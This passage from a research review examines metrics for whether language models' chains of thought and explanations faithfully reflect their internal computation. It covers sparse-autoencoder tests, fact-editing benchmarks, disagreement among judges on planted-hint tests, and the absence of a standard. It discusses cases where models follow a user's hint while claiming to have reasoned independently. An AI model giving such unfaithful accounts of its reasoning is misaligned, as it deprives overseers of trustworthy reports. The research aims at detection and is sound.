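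In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (September 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues asked whether a chain of thought activates the same features the model uses when it answers directly. They obtained the features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features.

They ran each question twice, once without a chain and once with one, and kept the cases where the answers agreed. At the position where the model gives its answer, they listed the features that were active in both runs. They then subtracted those features from the direct run and measured

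Δ*p* = P(answer) − P(answer without the shared features)

A large Δ*p* is evidence that the chain is faithful, because the direct answer depends on features that the chain also activates. A value near zero suggests that the chain may be a rationalisation. Earlier in 2026, Chen and colleagues had tested the opposite direction by copying features from a run with a chain into a run without one. If this raises the answer's probability, the chain's features can influence a direct answer, but a direct answer may not normally depend on them.

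Wang and colleagues tested five models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1.7 billion to 9 billion parameters, on school mathematics, logic puzzles and two sets of science questions. Removing the shared features had a large effect, while removing the same number of randomly chosen features had almost none, even when both removals changed the activations by the same amount.

The overlap between the two runs hardly predicted the effect of removing the shared features. When the overlap was above the median, Δ*p* was also above its median 54% of the time, compared with a baseline of 50%. Two runs can therefore share many features inside the network that have little effect on the answer.

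The result also depended on the layer. Δ*p* usually peaked in the middle-to-late layers, and in the Llama model it differed by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers. A researcher could make the same chain look faithful or unfaithful by choosing the layer, so Wang and colleagues recommend reporting either the peak or the average over all layers.

Some features with a large effect did not correspond to anything in the text of the chain of thought. For example, in a question about Chinese folk art, one shared feature responded to exam-style text translated from Chinese, which a chain of thought would be unlikely to mention.

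However, the test never compares the features with what the chain says. Both runs contain the same question and end in the same answer, so they would share many features even if the chain were nonsense. Wang and colleagues checked that the shared features do not merely represent the chosen answer or appear in every prompt. A stricter control would replace the chain with a false one that leads to the same answer. If Δ*p* stayed high, then a high Δ*p* would be weak evidence that the original chain was true.

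### Are internal explanations stable?

An attribution graph is itself an explanation, so it may change when someone rewords the prompt. Birardi and Paulo examined this with Gemma 2 2B. For each of 97 items, such as a city or a painting, they wrote five differently worded prompts with the same answer and built a graph for each. They then calculated the Jaccard index of the sets of features:

| Subject | All layers | Early layers | Late layers |
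|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Products and their founders | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Books and their authors | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Paintings and their painters | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

If the sets are the same size, an index of 0.47 means they share just under two-thirds of their features, and 0.29 means a little under half. All the overlaps were well above chance.

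Individual features were much steadier than the graphs. Their patterns of activity had a stability score above 0.90 in every subject, and they responded most strongly to the same token in 85% to 98% of comparisons. Both findings can hold because a graph includes only the most influential features, so a feature can respond to the same thing in every wording and still be left out of some graphs. In the film review example, a feature for mild praise might respond to both "not bad" and "decent" but appear in only one of the graphs.

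The overlap figures probably reflect differences between questions as well as differences in wording. Birardi and Paulo report 1,225 comparisons for the US states, exactly the number of possible pairs among 50 states, and their counts for the other subjects fit the same pattern. They therefore seem to have compared the features for one item with those for another, such as Dallas with Oakland. Those prompts have different answers, so their graphs ought to differ, especially in the late layers that prepare the answer. The overlap between two wordings of the same question could be much higher.

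This does not show how often a harmless rewording changes the internal computation, and researchers need to know that to decide whether an unstable explanation is unfaithful. The stability of individual features is still useful, because researchers can compare two graphs only if a feature means the same thing in both.

### What the internal methods miss

All these methods need access to the network's weights or activations, so Anthropic can trace its own models but its customers cannot. The other experiments used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, so there is little evidence of this kind about the models most people use now.

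Attribution graphs also depend on how well the features imitate the network. In an 18-layer test model, the best imitation predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, excluding those where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. For a single prompt, researchers can add error terms that make the outputs match exactly, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that the imitation and the original may still use different mechanisms.

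Even a good graph covers only part of the computation. It takes the attention weights as given, so for our review it could show that information from "not" reached "bad", but not why the network moved it there. In the cosine problem, the graph showed how the model used the suggested answer, but not why the model used it. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are the successes.

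Finally, someone has to translate the features into words before comparing them with an explanation. A person may need two hours to read a single graph, and different readers might group and name the features differently. Language models can write the labels more quickly, but a convincing label is weak evidence of what a feature does. Heap and colleagues (2025), cited by Birardi and Paulo, found that automatic interpretability scores can be similar for features from a trained network and from one with random weights. An intervention can show whether a feature labelled "Texas" does what its label suggests.

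When tracing and a successful swap agree, as they did for Dallas, an explanation that contradicts them is very probably wrong. An explanation that cites something absent from the graph is harder to judge, because the graph may be incomplete. Researchers therefore can't yet use these methods to check explanations in general.

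## Comparisons of the tests, and the lack of a standard

The same explanation can pass one test of faithfulness and fail another. Dhaini and colleagues applied two faithfulness metrics to four models' explanations on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions. The metrics gave opposite results in 48% of cases on average, close to the 50% expected from two coin flips. The rate ranged from 36% for Mistral 7B to 54% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* reports similar disagreement between metrics for attribution scores on tabular data.

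When two metrics that are both supposed to measure faithfulness disagree, at least one must be wrong, but researchers can't tell which from the disagreement alone. To find out, they need explanations that they already know to be faithful or unfaithful.

### Editing what a model knows

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, tested metrics for attribution by using random scores as the unfaithful explanations. This doesn't work for written explanations, because a string of random words isn't an explanation at all. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, instead edited the facts that a model relies on:

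1. Take a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?" and make two copies of the model.
2. Give one copy the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and the other the false fact that she is a lawyer. Both should now answer "no", for different reasons.
3. Write an explanation to fit each copy. "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.
4. Apply the metric to both explanations using the first copy, and check whether the faithful one gets the higher score.

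In the main experiments, the edit was a statement added to the prompt, with an instruction to use it. Zaman and Srivastava also tried MEMIT, which changes the model's weights.

The diagnosticity of a metric *F* is the share of pairs in which it scores the faithful explanation higher:

*D*(*F*) = (1/|*Z*|) Σ 1[*F*(*uᵢ*) > *F*(*vᵢ*)]

*Z* is the set of pairs, *uᵢ* is the faithful explanation in each pair, and *vᵢ* is the unfaithful one. The bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A perfect metric scores 1, and a metric that assigns random numbers scores about 0.5.

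The fact-checking questions followed the pattern above. Zaman and Srivastava also used three other tasks:

- Analogies: Athens is to Greece as Paris is to which country? One copy has the real capitals, and the other has a different city as the capital of France. Both should answer "France", but only the first can do so because Paris is the capital.
- Counting: how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits? The answer is two for an unedited model, and also for one that classes countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture.
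- Multi-step reasoning: do more people today descend from Genghis Khan than from Julius Caesar? One copy has Genghis Khan with seven children and the other with eleven, and the answer is "yes" either way.

The table gives the diagnosticity of seven metrics, with results for Qwen 2.5 7B before the slash and Gemma 2 9B after it. CC-SHAP appears twice because it can score both post hoc rationales and chains of thought.

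| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP (rationales) | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| Simulatability | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Inserted word | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Early answering | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
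| Adding mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP (chains) | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

No metric scored significantly above chance (0.5) on every task with both models. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring above 0.5 in all eight measurements and significantly so in five, but its best score was only 0.61. No metric scored significantly above chance on the multi-step questions, but there were only 200 of them, so even a score of 0.56 could be luck.

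Some results depended heavily on the model. On fact-checking, the filler-token metric gave the faithful explanation the higher score in 82% of pairs with Qwen but only 28% with Gemma, which is worse than guessing. Larger models didn't reliably improve the results. When Zaman and Srivastava went from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to one with 72 billion, the score for paraphrasing rose from 0.74 to 0.94 on counting but fell from 0.71 to 0.40 on analogies.

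### Ties and failed edits

The inserted-word test gives only a pass or a fail, and both explanations usually pass because an inserted word rarely changes the answer. The formula counts a tie as a failure, so the test's zeros don't mean that it always scored the wrong explanation higher.

Suppose a pass-or-fail metric gives both explanations the same score in 90 pairs out of 100, scores the faithful one higher in 8, and scores the unfaithful one higher in 2. Its diagnosticity is 0.08, although it ranked 8 of the 10 pairs it separated correctly. Counting each tie as half a success would give 0.08 + 0.45 = 0.53. The low scores therefore show that such metrics seldom distinguish between two explanations, and 0.5 is the wrong baseline for them.

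Zaman and Srivastava also replaced pass-or-fail verdicts with changes in probability for the four metrics that corrupt a chain of thought. Diagnosticity rose every time, in one case from 0.008 to 0.824. They conclude that continuous metrics are better, but much of the rise is automatic because two probabilities are hardly ever equal. A continuous metric with no information about faithfulness would still get about 0.5.

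The method also depends on the edits having worked. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava measured whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other. It did in nearly all the fact-checking pairs but in fewer than half of the analogy pairs, probably because the edits conflicted with well-known facts about capitals.

Failed edits can hide a good metric. Let *r* be the share of pairs whose labels are right, and *a* the accuracy of the metric. If the two are independent,

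*D* = *ra* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*)

When *r* is 0.5, *D* is 0.5 however good the metric is. When *r* is 0.4, a perfect metric gets 0.4 and a metric that is always wrong gets 0.6. CC-SHAP's extreme scores on analogies, 0.94 and 0.32, are therefore hard to interpret. The probability check is also imperfect, because a sentence about capitals may be more or less likely than one about cities for reasons unrelated to the edit. Fact-checking gives the fairest comparison, but only paraphrasing and CC-SHAP scored above 0.5 on it with both models, and by small margins.

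The choice of editing method seems to matter more than Zaman and Srivastava suggest. They report a correlation of 0.91 between the fact-checking scores from the two methods and take this as strong agreement. But the correlation depends on simulatability and the inserted-word test, which scored close to zero with both methods. Without those two, the correlation between the published scores is −0.37. The filler-token metric, for example, fell from 0.82 to 0.46 when MEMIT made the edits.

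### Tasks whose answers reveal the computation

Researchers can also test a model without modifying it, by choosing questions whose answers reveal how the model must have reached them. Suppose a researcher asks for the third letter of the surname of the playwright who wrote *Hamlet*. A model that answers "a" has very probably retrieved the name Shakespeare. If its chain of thought attributes the play to Marlowe, the chain is unfaithful.

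Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, built 13 tasks on this principle. Their benchmark, BonaFide, contains 3,066 labelled chains of thought from 10 models. They report results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faithful chain scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Because ties count as half, AUROC is fairer to pass-or-fail metrics than diagnosticity is.

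Most metrics were close to chance, heavily biased towards one verdict, and worse on longer chains. The best metric on whole chains scored 0.70, which means it would misorder about three pairs in ten. A different metric did best on single steps, scoring 0.59. Neither kept its advantage in other settings, and both were expensive to run.

These results are harder to dismiss than the diagnosticity scores because they don't depend on an edit succeeding. But Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that this kind of ground truth is tied to particular tasks. The same method would not work for our film review, because many ways of reading the review could lead to the label "positive". A metric that does well on BonaFide might still fail on tasks like this.

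Another benchmark, *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen and colleagues, 2026), uses experts' judgments as the reference. It compares eleven ways of detecting unfaithful chains and finds detection harder with more advanced models and on questions that require a lot of knowledge. But experts cannot see the model's computation, so a metric that agrees with them may be measuring plausibility.

A simpler check is to run a test on material that should have no effect. *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (Sun, Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to the unlearning test and finds that unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text also changes the scores substantially. This strengthens the suspicion that some of the apparent faithfulness comes from general damage to the model.

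### Three judges of the same reasoning

The planted-cue test needs a judge to decide whether an explanation acknowledges the cue. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, investigated how much the result depends on the judge. The data were 10,276 chains of thought from 12 open models, all from cases where the model had switched to a wrong answer suggested by a hint. Three automatic judges assessed every chain:

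| Judge | Chains judged faithful |
|---|---|
| A search for 38 patterns of words, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| The same search, plus a vote by three language models on the chains it missed | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% |

The choice of judge also changed the ranking of the models. The voting panel judged 98.9% of Qwen3.5-27B's chains faithful, which put it first of the 12 models, but Sonnet judged only 68.3% faithful, which put it seventh. OLMo-3.1-32B ranked ninth with the panel and third with Sonnet. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90.

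Most of the disagreement was about what counts as acknowledging a hint. Suppose a user says that our film review is negative, and the model writes, "The user thinks this is negative. Having looked closely at the wording, I agree." The word search finds a mention of the user's opinion, so the chain passes. Sonnet was meant to assess whether the chain presents the hint as a reason for the answer. The chain fails that test because it attributes the answer to the model's own reading of the wording.

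Young considers both readings defensible. For someone who wants to know why the label changed, dependence seems the better standard. The model switched to "negative" after reading the user's opinion, so its claim that it based the label on the wording is probably false. A mere mention is still useful to someone monitoring the model because it shows them where to look.

The two standards diverged most on hints of this kind, where someone expresses an opinion. The panel passed 97.3% of those chains and Sonnet 53.9%. In 883 cases the panel passed a chain that Sonnet failed, and in only two did the reverse happen. Cohen's kappa corrects the rate of agreement for chance:

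κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the judges were independent. The panel and Sonnet agreed on 56.5% of the opinion hints, but with pass rates of 97.3% and 53.9% they would have agreed on 53.7% by chance. Kappa was therefore only 0.06, compared with 0.42 for hints that exposed the grading system.

Young's figures for the word search contain an error. The results by hint type imply an overall rate of about 82%, but the results by model imply the published 74.4%. The figures for the panel and for Sonnet are consistent, so those two can still be compared. The study has no human labels, so it can't show how often each judge was right by its own standard.

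Published rates from different studies are even less comparable. For DeepSeek-R1, the panel's rate was 94.8% and Sonnet's was 74.8%, while Chen and colleagues had reported 39% using a different version of the model and a different judge prompt. Young recommends publishing the judge's full prompt, using at least two judges and reporting the range. Running Sonnet on all 10,276 chains cost $48.99, so using a second judge is affordable.

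### A metric that ranked two models in the wrong order

Some metrics avoid judges by measuring how information moves through the network. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, start from the idea that whatever in the prompt affects the answer should pass through the chain of thought. If a hint affects the answer without passing through the chain, a reader of the chain won't learn about it.

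One of their metrics compares the model's answer with and without access to the chain:

KL-Nec = *D*ₖₗ( *p*(*A* | *P*, *C*) ‖ *p*(*A* | *P*) )

*P* is the prompt, *C* the chain and *A* the answer. *D*ₖₗ measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. A large value means that hiding the chain changes the answer a lot, which should indicate that the model uses the chain.

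Jia and colleagues validated their metrics on two models, using graduate-level science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Four language models judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. By this criterion, 89.4% of Qwen3-8B's chains were faithful, compared with 54.3% of those from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. KL-Nec wrongly ranked the DeepSeek model as more faithful, and the difference was statistically significant.

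Metrics based on gradients ranked the models correctly, as did one that measures how well an outside model can infer the answer from the chain. This is weak evidence for these metrics. With only two models, a random ranking would be right half the time. A statistically significant result shows that the models differ on the metric, but their differences in size or training could explain that. The reference ranking came from language-model judges, and Young found that such judges can themselves reverse a ranking. KL-Nec may correctly measure how much a model uses its chain, which may be a different matter from whether the chain mentions using the hint.

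Jia and colleagues found another fault in a related metric that hides the prompt instead of the chain. When a model was nearly certain of its answer, the score depended strongly on exactly how certain it was. Training often makes models more certain, so the score could change after training even if the faithfulness of the chains did not.

### Training on one metric and measuring the others

If two metrics measure the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its score on the other. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* tests this on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers sampled several chains of thought for each question, scored them with one metric, and trained the model towards the highest-scoring chain.

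Training on one of the four chain-corruption metrics improved another of them in 45 of 72 comparisons on elementary science and 51 of 72 on logic questions. If improvements and declines were equally likely, about 36 of each 72 would be improvements. The metrics therefore have something in common, but improving one doesn't reliably improve another. Training on the unlearning test improved the other scores more consistently, in 47 of 55 comparisons, so the study recommends it as a training target. Given what Mitsuhashi and colleagues found, that recommendation seems premature, because chains can score better on a flawed test without being more faithful.

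### Why no standard exists

The main obstacle to a standard test of faithfulness is that nobody knows the true explanation for an ordinary model's answer on an ordinary task. Researchers can test a metric on edited models and specially built tasks, where the true explanation is at least partly known, but the metric may not perform as well when a model judges a film review or a loan application.

Researchers also define faithfulness in different ways. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), a study of synthetic problems, distinguishes two definitions. Under the first, a chain of reasoning is faithful if its steps are consistent with each other and with the answer. The second also requires that when an experimenter replaces an intermediate step with one that doesn't fit the question, the answer follows the replacement. A model that finds the answer first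 and then writes a matching chain meets only the first definition.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such differences are to be expected. In their view "accurately reflects the model's behaviour" is an incomplete specification, and anyone who turns it into a metric for attribution scores or lists of important words has to make three further choices. A lender that wants to test an explanation of a refusal would face them as follows:

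- Comparisons: should the lender compare the applicant with an average applicant, or with the most similar one who got a loan?
- Assessment: does the explanation succeed if changing the cited factor lowers the risk score, or only if it reverses the decision?
- Aggregation: should the result be an average over all comparisons, or the worst case?

Each choice can change which explanation is rated more faithful. Suppose one explanation mispredicts the change in the risk score by 1, 1 and 10 points in three comparisons, and another is off by 5 points each time. The first has a smaller average error (4 points against 5) but a larger worst error (10 against 5). Measuring the model further would not settle which is more faithful, because the lender must first decide which kind of error matters.

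Agreeing on a standard is even harder because the tests require different levels of access. Some need only prompts and answers, while others need the raw chain of thought or the weights. Most customers could not apply a standard that tested claims about the model's internal method, so a standard that customers of closed models could apply would have to leave those claims untested.

Without a standard, researchers choose their own measures. In *Bridging trust and performance in intelligent systems*, Arul Selvam and Tamije Selvy (2026) list the shortage of standard datasets and metrics among the main gaps in research on explaining language models. They report that their method improves fidelity by up to 15–20% on "standardized" insertion and deletion metrics. They appear to mean that they applied one protocol throughout their experiments, which makes their own comparisons fair but doesn't establish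 a standard for the field.

### A legal duty without a metric

US credit law already requires accurate explanations. A lender that refuses an application must send the applicant an adverse action notice stating the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the wording of the regulations and the purpose of the legislation require these reasons to reflect what the model's decision was actually based on. If the model refused an applicant because of their postcode, the lender could not properly cite low income as the reason.

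The duty doesn't determine how to measure accuracy. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure proposed by a US bank, which ranks notices of a fixed length by the average contribution of the factors they cite, calculated with a version of Shapley values. They conclude that the legal setting justifies some of the procedure's choices but doesn't settle others, and that its mathematical properties don't settle them either. Fokkema and colleagues proved that an attribution method can have attractive formal properties and still not show an applicant what to change.

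The procedure also scores the separate factors in an application. A lender using a language model that wrote its own reasons would need a further test of whether those reasons were true. Shanklin and colleagues cite a related worry from earlier legal work that a company can pick the explanation that is hardest to contest when the requirement is ambiguous.

### Requirements for a standard test

Wang argues that language models should not yet get credit for explaining human decisions. A model may predict what people choose and attach a convincing reason to each choice, but a good predictor followed by a good storyteller could do the same without identifying why anyone chose anything. Wang sets four conditions for the stronger claim. They apply just as well to a model's explanations of its own answers, and the examples here adapt them to the film review:

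1. Specify the target. "The label depended on 'not'" is a claim about the input, while "the network reversed the meaning of 'bad'" is a claim about its method.
2. Rule out weaker rivals. If a second model that sees only the review and the label writes rationales that do equally well on the test, the test can't distinguish a report of the computation from a plausible guess.
3. Use evidence that suits the target, such as deleting "not" for the first claim and intervening inside the network for the second.
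4. State the scope. Success on short film reviews doesn't establish that the model explains medical decisions faithfully.

Wang rejects a universal score or pass mark, and would standardise what researchers report instead of which metric they use. One objection is that an explanation that helps its reader deserves the name whatever its source. Wang accepts that such explanations are useful but wants a separate name for that achievement. A stronger objection is that regulators need a threshold, since a lender can't comply with a reporting format alone. But a pass mark on a metric that misorders three pairs in ten would certify many false explanations, so agreed reporting is the more realistic aim for now.

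A metric would also have to pass several tests before it could serve as a standard. It should tell more faithful explanations from less faithful ones, when their faithfulness is known, on several tasks and models, with ties reported separately. It should show no effect on controls such as shuffled text, and different judges should get similar results with it. Researchers would need larger samples too. They would need about 780 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that a metric's true diagnosticity is 0.55 rather than 0.5. Two hundred pairs are enough only if the true value is about 0.6 or higher.

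### Using several imperfect tests

Until such a metric exists, several researchers recommend combining the existing ones. Sun concludes that the metrics capture different aspects of faithfulness and should be used together. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* warns against relying on planted hints alone and recommends adding chain corruption and methods that trace how an influence passes through the chain.

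Combining tests helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all explanations are faithful, and a test passes 60% of the faithful ones and 40% of the unfaithful ones. A pass then raises the probability of faithfulness from 50% to 60%. If three such tests make independent errors, passing all of them multiplies the odds by 1.5 each time, to 3.375 to 1, or about 77%. If all three make the same errors, the probability stays at 60%. A model that can answer without its chain of thought will fail early answering, filler tokens and added mistakes for the same reason. A planted-cue test or an intervention inside the network would therefore add more evidence than a fourth test that corrupts the chain.

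Averaging the results into one score would hide conflicts between tests, which can be meaningful. If an explanation passes a deletion test but omits a planted hint that changed the answer, it is incomplete, and a developer looking for a fault should keep searching. Evaluators should also choose the tests before seeing the results, because a company that runs ten metrics and publishes only the most favorable one can make almost any explanation look faithful.
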